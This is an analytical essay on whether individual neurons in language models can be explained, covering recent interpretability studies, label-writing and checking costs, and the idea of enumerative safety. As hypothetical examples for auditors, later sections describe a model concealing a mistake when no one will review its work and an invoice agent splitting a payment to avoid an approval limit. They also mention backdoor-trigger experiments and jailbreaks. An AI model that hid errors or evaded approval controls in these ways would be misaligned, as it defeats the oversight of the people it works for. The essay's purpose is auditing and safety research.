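In an essay he presents as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that the triggers of a polysemantic neuron are usually related and that researchers misread the early evidence. Some of that evidence came from his own work, including the circuit of car and dog neurons in InceptionV1 and the low scores from OpenAI's project.

He went back to InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same images, but with architectural changes that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He thinks flaws in the original architecture made its late layers overflow, and that the weak tools of the time made the result look even more confused.

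He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which in effect tests superposition. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they have too few neurons, the neurons in the smallest versions should respond to the most arbitrary mixtures of concepts. Instead, they covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars of every kind, where a larger network would have several for particular kinds of car.

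The toy models packed unrelated features together when space was short, which seems to contradict this. But their features were independent random numbers, so there were no broader categories for the network to use instead. Real images contain similar things, such as sports cars and taxis. A network short of neurons can save space by treating these alike, which may hurt its performance less than mixing cars with dogs.

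Cammarata and Olah had thought the car circuit stored the car temporarily in the dog neurons, so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. He never saw another circuit like it and knows of no published example.

He thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron in training starts responding to something related to what it already detects, then to something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would find two unrelated triggers, but each step between them was small. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original, messy architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they too were extending their responses to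 related inputs.

A sceptic could reply that a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so finding one after the fact is weak evidence. Watching neurons during training is a better test, because it could show that the steps happened in a different order. If "do it yourself" had appeared before "diy", the explanation would be wrong for that neuron.

Even if Cammarata is right about the cause, that may not help an auditor much. Someone with the label "the letters 'iy'" would have no reason to expect a response to "do it yourself", whether the neuron acquired that trigger by generalizing or by arbitrary packing. The cause matters more for how hard it is to find a neuron's other triggers. If they developed from related meanings, the main trigger gives some idea of where to look for them, which it wouldn't if the packing were arbitrary.

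The success with InceptionV1 may also be partly due to its task. Unlike a language model, it is trained to sort its inputs into a fixed list of categories that people named in advance, so training strongly pushes its last layer toward concepts that people have words for.

### What counts as one job

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and they do not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. By comparison, he says the 2023 OpenAI project could interpret about 1.7 percent of neurons, on its most generous measure. Goodfire found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

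The estimate is for poles, and each neuron has two, so a neuron with one job per pole can still have two unrelated jobs. If the quality of the two poles were independent, both would be clean in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of neurons. The 2 to 4 percent of poles that nobody understands is also a large number, roughly 65,000 to 130,000 in Qwen3-32B, which has about 1.6 million MLP neurons and so about 3.3 million poles.

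Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent depends on choices, such as how far down the activation range to look. His example is a neuron for the *Titanic*. Its strongest activations are on text about the ship, but its weaker ones include stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The neuron has one job if only the strongest activations count. If the weaker ones count too, it has one job or three, depending on whether "ships and technology of the *Titanic*'s time" is a single job. Similarly, a neuron that responds to closely related idioms in two languages has one job or two, depending on whether the languages are counted separately.

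The results also depend on the tool used to explain the neurons. An automatic audit reported several unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron, but Cammarata found that many of these were cases where the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it had looked only at the text before each activation. Such errors make neurons seem less explainable than they are, though a tool that accepts vague descriptions would overstate how explainable they are. In the sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but he calls these samples relatively small.

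He included the 90 percent figure because early readers felt lost without a number, and he warns against relying on it. That is reasonable for an essay about why concepts share a neuron, but the number matters most to someone who wants to know how much of a model is left to explain. Without a fixed cutoff and a rule for what counts as one thing, two careful teams could get quite different answers. inneratom-ai, the group that wrote *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, plans a labelling study to test the figure.

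### Keeping only the strongest activations

The essay's technical companion, by Tigges and colleagues, also comes from Goodfire, and Cammarata co-wrote it, so the two works do not independently confirm each other. Goodfire is an interpretability company and has an interest in neural networks being readable. Outside tests are therefore more valuable than usual.

Tigges and colleagues describe three ways that explaining neurons could have turned out to be hopeless. Single neurons might rarely play an identifiable role. They might respond strongly to so many kinds of text that no short description could cover them all. Or no description might be precise enough to predict their activations.

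The researchers' ablation experiment on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is relevant to the first of these. In each layer, the small MLPs that process a given token, called experts, contain 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9 percent.

The researchers chose the 320 neurons separately for each token, so a neuron that is negligible on one token may be among the strongest on the next. The result therefore doesn't show that 92 percent of the neurons hardly matter, and an auditor would still have to explain all of them. But it is a reason to concentrate on what each neuron does when it fires strongly.

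Bushnaq proposed judging an autoencoder by the training compute of an ordinary model that is equally bad, and the 2.9 percent rise in loss can be judged the same way. If ten times the compute lowers the loss by 10 percent, which is a made-up but plausible rate, the rise is equivalent to losing a little under half the compute. The best autoencoder Bushnaq knew of did far worse. It left only a tenth of the compute, even though it replaced a single layer and the pruning was applied to every layer at once. The pruned model is still noticeably less capable. Part of the paper deals with restoring its reasoning by keeping "double-negative" activations, those where both the gate and the up product are negative, which suggests that pruning by strength alone had damaged that reasoning.

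inneratom-ai's count of the neurons a model needs on each token, which allows the same 2.9 percent rise in loss, covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts and use every neuron on every token, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number a model needed on each token went up in every family:

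| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This is compatible with the claim that individual neurons have clear functions, since a larger model could use more such neurons at once. But it is a reason to doubt that sparsity will make large models easy to follow. A person who wanted to know why the largest Gemma 3 model produced one word would have to consider 286,000 active contributions, even if each had a good label.

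The circuits in Arora and colleagues' experiment were much smaller, at about 200 neurons, because the task was easier. With every other neuron fixed at its average, the circuits only had to preserve the model's preference between two forms of a verb in sentences built from a template. The neurons in the table have to preserve the model's predictions for ordinary text, whatever word comes next.

inneratom-ai also object to how Goodfire counted. Besides the experts it selects for each token, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact without including it in the total. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons instead of 7.8. The figures fit a shared expert with 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18 percent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, so that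 weak ones in the shared expert could go too, the model needed 12 percent. Goodfire's conclusion that the activations are sparse survives this correction, but the model is less sparse than the headline number implies.

Another objection is that neurons in models with experts may look selective partly because of how tokens are sorted. If the router, the component that assigns tokens to experts, sends one expert mostly numbers, every neuron in that expert will fire most strongly on a few kinds of token, because it rarely receives anything else. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method that does not use the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. Goodfire studied a different model, in which a token's expert depends much less on which token it is,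 and inneratom-ai say the result may not hold there.

### From strong firings to descriptions

Sparse activations could still be impossible to describe. Tigges and colleagues therefore traced the small circuit around each strong activation, worked out what it computed, and grouped similar circuits into what they call modes. For the recipe neuron, one mode might cover quantities in British recipes, with later neurons using the result to choose metric units. Another might cover the railway platforms.

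Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the great majority of their causal effect. The rest had only a few important modes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Measuring a mode by its share of the total effect is a sensible way to summarize what a neuron usually does, but it makes rare modes look unimportant. If the tornado mode makes up one in a thousand of the neuron's strong firings, its share will be tiny even if it completely changes the model's output each time. An auditor looking for a hidden trigger would also want the modes ranked by their largest effect on a single text.

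Goodfire then had agents run experiments on the neurons and write descriptions of them, and tested the descriptions in several ways. In the detection test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95 percent of the time when distinguishing passages where the neuron fired from random text.

Random text makes this test easy because it usually differs from the text that activates the neuron as obviously as a recipe differs from a football report. The score is also a poor guide to how many false alarms a description would cause in practice. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 percent of passages, and the judge is right about 95 percent of the passages where it fires and 95 percent of those where it doesn't. In 10,000 ordinary passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires, but it would also flag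 495 of the other 9,900, so more than four in five of its flags would be wrong. The description might still be accurate, since some of the errors would be the judge's.

The simulation test is harder. The researchers ablated a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a model had predicted from the neuron's description. For the neuron's strong activations, this reversed 73 percent of the recoverable damage. In a similar check by OpenAI in 2023, even explanations with a correlation of 0.9 had average ablation scores of 0.6 or less. The two figures use different formulas, so they can't be compared directly, but the new one is for a much more capable model, and OpenAI's scores worsened as the models it studied got larger.

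The 73 percent is a share of the ceiling on recovery, not of all the damage. Suppose ablating a neuron does 10 units of damage and the ceiling is 8. The description then recovers about 5.8 units, or 58 percent of the total damage. The test replaces only one neuron at a time, so it doesn't measure how the errors of many descriptions would combine.

### Reading what a neuron writes

Most of the argument that neurons can't be explained rests on what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, looked instead at what neurons output. A neuron that responds to a dozen subjects might still contribute only one thing if its output vector has one meaning.

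Reading the meaning of a vector takes some work, because only the last layer's output is in a form that the model converts directly into words. An older technique, the logit lens, ignores this and treats every layer as if it were the last. Shone and Dunlap used a newer one, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced. It estimates what the later layers will do to a vector. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

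J = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

The expression in brackets measures how much the final residual stream h at token t′ changes when the stream at layer ℓ and token t changes slightly. E averages this over all tokens t, all tokens t′ from t onward, and a thousand prompts. The average is a single matrix, J. Multiplying a vector by J, and then by the matrix that turns the final stream into token scores, gives a ranked list of the tokens that the vector tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over many prompts removes uses of the vector specific to one context.

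An example shows why J is necessary. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and the recipe neuron's output vector is (1, 0). The last layer reads "grams" along (0, 1), "cups" along (0, −1) and "the" along (1, 0). The logit lens multiplies the output vector directly by these directions, so it gives "the" a score of 1 and "grams" a score of 0, as if the neuron promoted "the" and had no effect on "grams". But if the later layers turn (1, 0) into (0.2, 1) on average, the J-lens correctly gives "grams" a score of 1, "the" 0.2 and "cups" −1.

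This let the researchers see that the "John" neuron contributes the same name to texts about password cracking and texts about the Gospels. The neuron looks polysemantic because it responds to unrelated inputs, but its output has a single function.

To find out how typical this is, Shone and Dunlap sampled cases and checked whether the neuron was contributing two unrelated concepts at once. It did so in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. If this result holds generally, much of what earlier researchers called polysemanticity is a property of the neurons' inputs, and labels for outputs could be much shorter than labels for inputs.

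But the result depends on what the lens can detect. The basic version finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. More importantly, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that most of a model's features lie outside the part of the stream that the lens can read. For example, a neuron that writes "John" together with a signal that only later neurons use, such as a count of the names so far, could appear through the lens to represent only one concept.

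The readings may also change as the tool improves. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. Their version, the J++ lens, sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each cluster, and combines the matrices using learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Any lens that multiplies by one matrix also relies on the assumption that a vector has the same meaning at every strength, which Hewitt's four-task steering vector shows is not always true.

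Knowing that a neuron writes "John" also doesn't tell an auditor which texts will make it do so. For a neuron that writes "comply" or "refuse", that would be the more important thing to know.

### Layers and facts

Shone and Dunlap also took up two other objections to studying neurons. One is that layers seem to represent the same concept in different ways. If so, nobody could compare a neuron in layer 10 with one in layer 25, and each layer would need its own dictionary. They tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them.

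This is plausible because every layer of a transformer adds to the same stream. But the agreement can't be exact. The J-lens needs a different matrix for each layer because representations shift as they pass through the model, and its readings are less abstract in the last few layers, where they follow the imminent output more closely. So the finding needs the qualifiers "roughly" and "most". Even rough agreement would save an auditor a lot of effort, because neurons that write similar vectors in different layers could share a description of their output.

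The other objection is that models seem to spread each fact over many neurons, so no neuron's label would mention it. The facts were spread out, but the neurons involved generally represented related concepts, and the model reached the answer by several routes that the researchers could interpret. For example, a fact about the fourth Gospel might involve neurons for the Bible, apostles and the name John.

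This fits with Arora and colleagues' experiment, in which a single neuron could change the answer to most questions about state capitals. That neuron seems to influence whether the model answers with a capital or a state. It doesn't determine the fact being asked for, which is the particular capital.

It is easier to find neurons related to a known fact than to predict the fact from the neurons. Given only the labels "Bible", "apostles" and "John", a reader could guess several facts, and some of them would be false. To recover what the model has learned, the reader would also need to know how strongly each neuron fires on the question and how their contributions add up. In their second post, which a later section discusses, Shone and Dunlap test whether neurons are useful for safety work despite this limitation.

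### Text that nobody tested

All of these results depend on the text in which researchers looked for activations. testingthewaters welcomes Goodfire's work but argues that the choice of text is of "paramount importance", because interpretability is supposed to reveal behaviour that nobody expected. A theory of neurons that works on familiar text has passed the less important half of the test. The post asks what documents and prompts Goodfire used and lists kinds of text on which its methods might fail:

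- **Patterns that exist only in the prompt.** For example, a researcher could invent a random process with hidden states, show the model a series of observations from it, and ask for the next one. Nothing in the training data would help.
- **Gibberish**, such as random words in a row.
- **Glitch tokens**, rare strings that make a model behave strangely.
- **System prompts and constitutions**, the documents that developers use to shape a model's character, and which later stages of training may have given special weight.
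- **Jailbreaks and other malicious prompts.**

The BERT study is a reason to take this seriously, because it found that a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset. A safety auditor would also look first at several items on the list. Jailbreaks get a model to do what its developers trained it not to do, and neurons that rarely matter in ordinary text could matter a great deal there.

Goodfire's agents wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in their corpus, but they based those passages on the neurons' descriptions. A passage that mentions Colorado in every clause may activate a Colorado neuron more strongly than any text in the corpus without showing whether the neuron also responds to tornadoes. Finding a response that the description leaves out requires running text that the description gives no reason to try.

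The objection would be fairly easy to test because Goodfire has already written its descriptions. Anyone with access to them could run the model on each kind of text in the list and repeat the detection and simulation tests with the same descriptions. testingthewaters adds a simple standard, that an explanation of the neurons should help a researcher predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt would. This standard is hard to meet on a jailbreak, because the prompt usually makes the attacker's aim obvious, so the explanation would have to help predict whether the model will go along with it.

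## What it would take to cover a whole frontier model

Explaining every neuron involves four jobs: writing the labels, checking them, reading them, and working out what the neurons do in combination. The objection that this doesn't scale lumps these jobs together, but the work they require grows at very different rates. Labels are already cheap to write, even for very large models, while the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of neurons.

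### Counting the neurons

In an ordinary dense model, the number of neurons is the number of layers times the width of each MLP, and developers of open models publish both figures. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in total. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers of 21,504, or 1,333,248. The Gemma total agrees with inneratom-ai's measurements, in which the 286,000 neurons the model needs per token are 21.5 percent of all its neurons.

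Mixture-of-experts models have far more. DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has three ordinary layers with 18,432 neurons each. Each of its other 58 layers has 256 experts that a router chooses among and one shared expert, all with 2,048 neurons. The total is

3 × 18,432 + 58 × 257 × 2,048 = 30,582,784

or 23 times as many as Gemma 3 27B. The router picks only eight experts per layer for each token, so about 1.1 million neurons are active at once, slightly fewer than in Gemma. But an auditor who wants a complete explanation has to describe all 30.6 million. It also takes more text to find out what each one does, because an expert that competes for tokens with 255 others receives only about one token in 32.

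Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the dimensions of their strongest models, which may well be larger.

### Writing the labels

In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million autoencoder features would cost about $200,000 (13 cents each) with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own pipeline and the open model Llama 3.1. Paulo and colleagues later put the cost of writing the labels alone at $200 per million. At that rate, one label for each pole of every neuron would cost about $530 for Gemma 3 27B and $12,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

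Transluce paid far more per neuron. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Transluce spent about $21,000 describing both poles of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Three quarters of the money went on a version of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, that wrote 25 candidate labels for each pole. The rest went on a simulator that scored the candidates so that the team could keep the best one. Writing the candidates cost about $700 per million, so most of the difference from Paulo and colleagues' price comes from writing 50 of them per neuron.

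At the October 2024 price of 4.6 cents per neuron, labelling every neuron in DeepSeek-V3 would cost $1.4 million. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Two years at that rate would reduce the bill to roughly $8,000. That estimate doesn't cover neuron labelling, and part of Transluce's bill was for rented processors, which don't get cheaper that fast. But even a fourfold fall each year would reduce the bill to about $88,000, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models.

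People could not realistically write the labels instead. The expert whose work Transluce used for comparison needed six hours to describe one pole each of 100 neurons. At that speed, describing both poles of every neuron would take about 80 working years for Gemma 3 27B and about 1,800 for DeepSeek-V3.

The expert's labels scored lower than Transluce's, averaging 0.55 against 0.61 on text not used for choosing among the labels. This comparison favoured Transluce's labels because the simulator had learned from similar ones, but they also scored slightly higher, 0.38 to 0.34, with an ordinary Llama model as the simulator. All four scores are well below 1. A label that scores 0.61 accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in a neuron's activations on the test excerpts, and the neuron fired strongly in most of those.

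Spending more on the same method has limited value. Choi and colleagues found that the average score of the best of k candidates follows a power law with a ceiling, roughly

score(k) ≈ ceiling − a × k^(−b)

The curve, fitted to the first 25 candidates, correctly predicted the scores for up to 50. Training the explainer on its own best labels raised the score it could reach. With 50 candidates, the trained version matched a score that the original would have needed about 150 to reach. But generating more candidates can't add evidence missing from the excerpts, which all came from the top of the activation range.

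Agents that run experiments, like those Tigges and colleagues used, can collect more evidence but cost more per neuron. At a hypothetical $1 of computing per neuron, labeling every neuron in DeepSeek-V3 would cost $31 million. A large developer could pay that, particularly if the price were falling, so writing labels is no longer the main obstacle.

### Databases that cover a whole model

A few models already have a label for every neuron. OpenAI labeled GPT-2 XL first, and Transluce later labeled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both sets of labels describe what makes a neuron fire. Transluce drew its excerpts from 10 billion tokens of web text and a million chat conversations. It also labeled each neuron's two poles separately. For example, one neuron responds to the American West Coast at one pole and the East Coast at the other.

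The *Neuron Persona Library* goes at the problem from the output side. Its makers took Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, and pushed each of the 442,368 neurons up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?" To push a neuron, they added a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream after its layer:

h ← h ± α × r × (output vector / its length)

where r is the typical length of the stream at that layer. They began with α = 1.25 and tried smaller values if the reply was incoherent. In 34,220 of the 884,736 final replies, or 3.9 percent, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. Pushing one neuron in layer 7 made it say that it was a smallpox virus.

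This experiment covered the whole model, with almost 1.9 million replies including retries, and Claude Haiku 5.5 categorised the results. But it shows little about what the neurons normally do. At the starting strength, the added vector is longer than the residual stream, so the smallpox reply doesn't show that the neuron represents smallpox on ordinary text. The researchers also tried only one prompt, and no person has checked the labels. About a third of the replies to strong pushes changed when the researchers processed them in a different batch. Clear personas were more stable, with 536 of 580 reproducing.

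An auditor would need both kinds of entry for the same model, with the effects on the output tested at strengths the neurons actually reach.

### Checking the labels

Checking labels costs more than writing them because each label must be tested on many passages. Paulo and colleagues estimated the price of several tests with 100 passages per label. The table applies their prices to three models, with two labels per neuron. The tests use a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, except in the final column, which uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet doesn't provide the token probabilities that the faster kind of simulation requires.

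| Model | Writing | Detection test | Simulation in one pass | Simulation token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | $120 | $3,600 | $22,000 | $1.3 million |
| Gemma 3 27B | $530 | $16,000 | $96,000 | $5.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $12,000 | $360,000 | $2.2 million | $134 million |

Even the detection test costs about 29 times as much as writing the labels. Comparing vectors from a small embedding model would be much cheaper, at about $31,000 for DeepSeek-V3, but in Paulo and colleagues' experiments the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with people's judgements, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing.

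Transluce made simulation cheaper by training an 8-billion-parameter model to predict activations directly from a label. Scoring a million candidate labels on 25 excerpts each cost about $230. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that such training could produce the kind of private code that OpenAI had its contractors look for.

A hundred passages are also too few for a neuron that fires only under rare conditions. With 10,000 passages per label, the detection test for DeepSeek-V3 would cost $36 million at the prices in the table. Falling prices will lower this cost too, but real examples of a condition that hardly ever occurs will still be scarce.

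An auditor could save money by checking a random sample. If 3,000 labels drawn at random all turn out to be correct, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.1 percent. That would still allow up to about 61,000 wrong labels among DeepSeek-V3's 61 million, and the auditor wouldn't know which ones they were.

### Reading the labels

At five seconds per label, a person would need nearly two working years to read Gemma 3 27B's labels and about 42 to read DeepSeek-V3's. A language model could read them much faster. Transluce's candidate labels averaged about 26 tokens, so a set for DeepSeek-V3 would be about 1.6 billion tokens. A small model could have read that many for a few hundred dollars at 2024 prices.

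Searching the labels would require knowing what to look for. A search for labels that mention deception will miss a neuron labelled "formal apologies" that also fires when the model is about to hide a mistake. Choi and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they used their labels to investigate Llama's errors. Some "bible" neurons were active on text that had nothing to do with the Bible.

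They concluded that even readable labels need further processing before people can use them. Their interface grouped the neurons relevant to a user's question into clusters, but the clusters were sometimes uninformative. Clustering also hides exceptions by design. If 400 neurons about cooking form one cluster, a user has little reason to open it and find the one that also responds to something dangerous.

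Comparing two versions of a model is another way to shorten the list. Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. An auditor can then read the labels of the neurons that changed most to look for behaviour that the fine-tuning introduced. The comparison won't reveal behaviour that the original model already had, because both versions would have it.

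### Neurons in combination

A model with n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of neurons, which is about 47 billion for GPT-2 XL, 889 billion for Gemma 3 27B and 468 trillion for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 has about 100 times as many neurons as GPT-2 XL and about 10,000 times as many pairs. At $200 per million labels, labeling every pair would cost $178 million for Gemma and $94 billion for DeepSeek-V3, not counting groups of three or more.

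Most of these pairs can't matter much, but it is hard to tell in advance which ones do. The architecture rules out very few. Two neurons in the same layer can't influence each other in a single pass through the model, because both read the stream before either writes to it, but in Gemma this removes only about one pair in 62.

The weights are also an unreliable guide, because neurons, like features, can have strong connections by accident. In Gemma's stream of 5,376 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.014. There are so many pairs of neurons that about half a million would have a dot product more than five times that large by chance.

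Circuit methods also take activity into account, and they reduce the number of pairs far more. Llama 3.1 8B has 105 billion pairs of neurons. Arora and colleagues could control its choice of verb with roughly 100 neurons, which form only 4,950 pairs, few enough for an agent to examine every one.

The saving applies to one task at a time. Ten thousand tasks of that size would involve at most 50 million pairs, which is still manageable, but they would cover a dangerous behaviour only if someone had included it in the list. The reduction is much smaller if the aim is to explain predictions on any text, because the 286,000 neurons that Gemma needs on a typical token form about 41 billion pairs.

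The pair count probably exaggerates the difficulty in one respect, because later neurons often respond to combinations of earlier ones. For example, one neuron might fire when the model has made a mistake, and another when nobody will review its work. A later neuron might fire only when both are active, and then push the model toward concealing the mistake. A correct label for that neuron would describe the interaction, so nobody would have to study the pair separately. If each neuron in Gemma had 50 important inputs (again an invented figure), there would be 67 million connections to understand instead of 889 billion pairs.

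This doesn't help with combinations that no single neuron detects, such as the hypothetical "Michael" and "Jordan" neurons that point to basketball only when their effects are added up.

Such combinations are especially hard to observe in a mixture-of-experts model. If DeepSeek-V3 routed tokens independently in different layers, two particular experts in different layers would both process about one token in 1,024. Suppose one neuron in each expert fires strongly on 1 percent of the tokens it receives. In a sample of 10 million tokens, a researcher would expect to see both neurons fire strongly on the same token about once.

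### Attention heads and weights

Neuron labels leave out the attention blocks. Each block has several heads, each of which computes which earlier tokens to use and what to copy from them. Models have relatively few heads. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced pages for exploring more than 36,000 heads across 37 models, or about 1,000 per model.

Each head is much harder to describe than a neuron, though. On a text of 1,000 tokens, a neuron produces 1,000 activations, while a head assigns about 500,000 weights, one for each pairing of a token with itself or an earlier token. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, which introduced the HeadVis tool behind those pages, a head also combines two circuits and can write in many directions, while a neuron writes in only one. A head can also seem to do something quite different on a narrow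 set of texts than on a broad one. The Neuronpedia pages let researchers inspect heads and form hypotheses about what they do, but those hypotheses still have to be tested.

This gap affects the explanation of neurons too. In the example of the concealed mistake, the information that nobody will review the work might come from a sentence thousands of tokens earlier. An attention head would have to carry it forward, and the neurons' labels wouldn't explain why it only sometimes did so.

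Labels also leave out most of what is in the weights. Choi and colleagues describe their method as covering "the what, not the how". A neuron in Gemma 3 27B has three vectors of 5,376 numbers each, or 16,128 weights, and a label of about 20 words summarises their effect on a sample of text. Those weights determine exactly how the neuron will respond to an unfamiliar input. Turning them into a readable account of the mechanism would be a separate project, and the figures above don't include its cost.

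### The neurons left over

If the labels are good and Cammarata's estimate is right, nobody understands 2 to 4 percent of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, or 65,000 to 130,000 poles. At the same rate, DeepSeek-V3 would have 1.2 to 2.4 million such poles.

If those poles are a random selection, they are not very worrying. With 3 percent of poles unexplained, a harmful mechanism with 200 neurons would have about six in the unexplained part, and an auditor could study the other 194. The chance that a five-neuron mechanism would fall entirely in the unexplained part is about one in 40 million. Only a mechanism that depends on a single neuron would have a real chance, 3 percent, of being completely hidden.

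The selection may not be random. In Transluce's results, neurons that were hard for the expert to explain tended to be hard for the automated explainer too. In several layers of Llama, the scores also had two peaks, which suggests a distinct group of neurons that short labels describe badly. It isn't clear what those neurons have in common. They might do very little, respond to long stretches of context, or combine several functions, and only some of these possibilities would concern an auditor.

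The choice of text also affects how many features activate. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through one model, 15 percent of the features in a large autoencoder never activated. With text closer to the autoencoder's training data, the share fell to 1 percent. The first sample had contained nothing that triggered most of the inactive features.

This problem is harder to notice with neurons than with autoencoder features. A feature that never activates is easy to spot, but a neuron nearly always has some activation, so an explainer will always find five top excerpts and can write a plausible label from them. If the neuron's real trigger is absent from the sample, the label will be wrong, but the neuron will still count as understood. The rare behaviour that matters most to an auditor could therefore be outside the 2 to 4 percent, among neurons with high-scoring labels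 that describe only what they usually do.

Researchers could measure this by training models to show a hidden behaviour in response to a secret trigger. They would label the neurons without using the trigger, identify the neurons that carry the behaviour, and calculate what share of those had been marked as not understood. If the share is close to 3 percent, the unexplained neurons are probably random with respect to that behaviour. A share of 30 percent would mean that auditors should study the unexplained neurons first. The experiment would also show how many of the neurons carrying the behaviour had received a confident label that omitted it.

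## Whether safety requires every neuron to be explained

A developer might label every neuron in a model, check the labels, find nothing alarming and hope to conclude that the model is safe. Researchers sometimes call this hope enumerative safety. The approach is to list everything a model represents, then make claims about the whole list.

The idea comes from Anthropic's early interpretability work. In 2021, in a passage that testingthewaters quotes, Elhage and colleagues compared their goal to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped this might even let researchers anticipate safety problems in models not yet built. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) linked safety to having a full list of a model's features, which would let someone make claims about all of them, such as that none plays a certain role. Chris Olah returned to the idea in an informal essay in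 2023.

These researchers had features in mind because they thought neurons mixed unrelated concepts. If most neurons are readable after all, the argument becomes simpler in one respect, because a model has a known number of neurons, while nobody can tell when a dictionary of features is complete.

### Four premises

Applied to neurons, the argument needs four premises:

1. Every dangerous mechanism in the model is made of neurons.
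2. Every neuron has a correct description that researchers can find.
3. Anyone who reads a dangerous neuron's description will recognise the danger.
4. Neurons that look harmless one at a time are also harmless together.

If all four are true, a complete explanation is enough to show that a model is safe. It may not be necessary, though, because researchers might find the dangerous mechanisms with much less.

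The first premise is false as it stands, because attention heads also do part of the computation, so an auditor would have to add them to the list. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, that networks don't naturally divide into neurons and heads at all. Everything an MLP computes still passes through its neurons, but a mechanism may be spread over them in a way that makes their labels unhelpful. Part of a mechanism can also be outside the model. For example, an agent that keeps notes between sessions could store a plan in them.

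The evidence for the second premise is much better than it was in 2023, although some neurons remain unexplained and every test so far has used a sample of text. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. No set of neuron labels comes close to predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs. Achieving other practical goals is a far less demanding standard, and much of the disagreement below is about which standard safety requires.

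In 2022, Elhage and colleagues pointed out a difficulty with the third premise. A model has to represent deception to follow a detective novel or warn a user about a scam, so finding a deception neuron shows very little. An auditor needs to know whether the neuron ever helps produce the model's own lies. A correct description can also be too strange to alarm anyone. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2) using Fourier transforms, a method researchers understood only in retrospect. "Rises and falls in waves as the number increases" could be an accurate label for one of its neurons, but few readers would guess from it that the neuron helps add numbers.

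The fourth premise seems to me the weakest, 

because ordinary abilities can add up to a harmful one. Take an agent that pays a company's invoices, where any payment over $10,000 needs a manager's approval. The agent splits an $18,000 payment into two of $9,000. The neurons involved might have the labels "approval limits", "dividing a task into parts" and "amounts just below a threshold". All of these are accurate, and an agent that handles invoices ought to have such neurons. Nothing requires a further neuron for evading controls.

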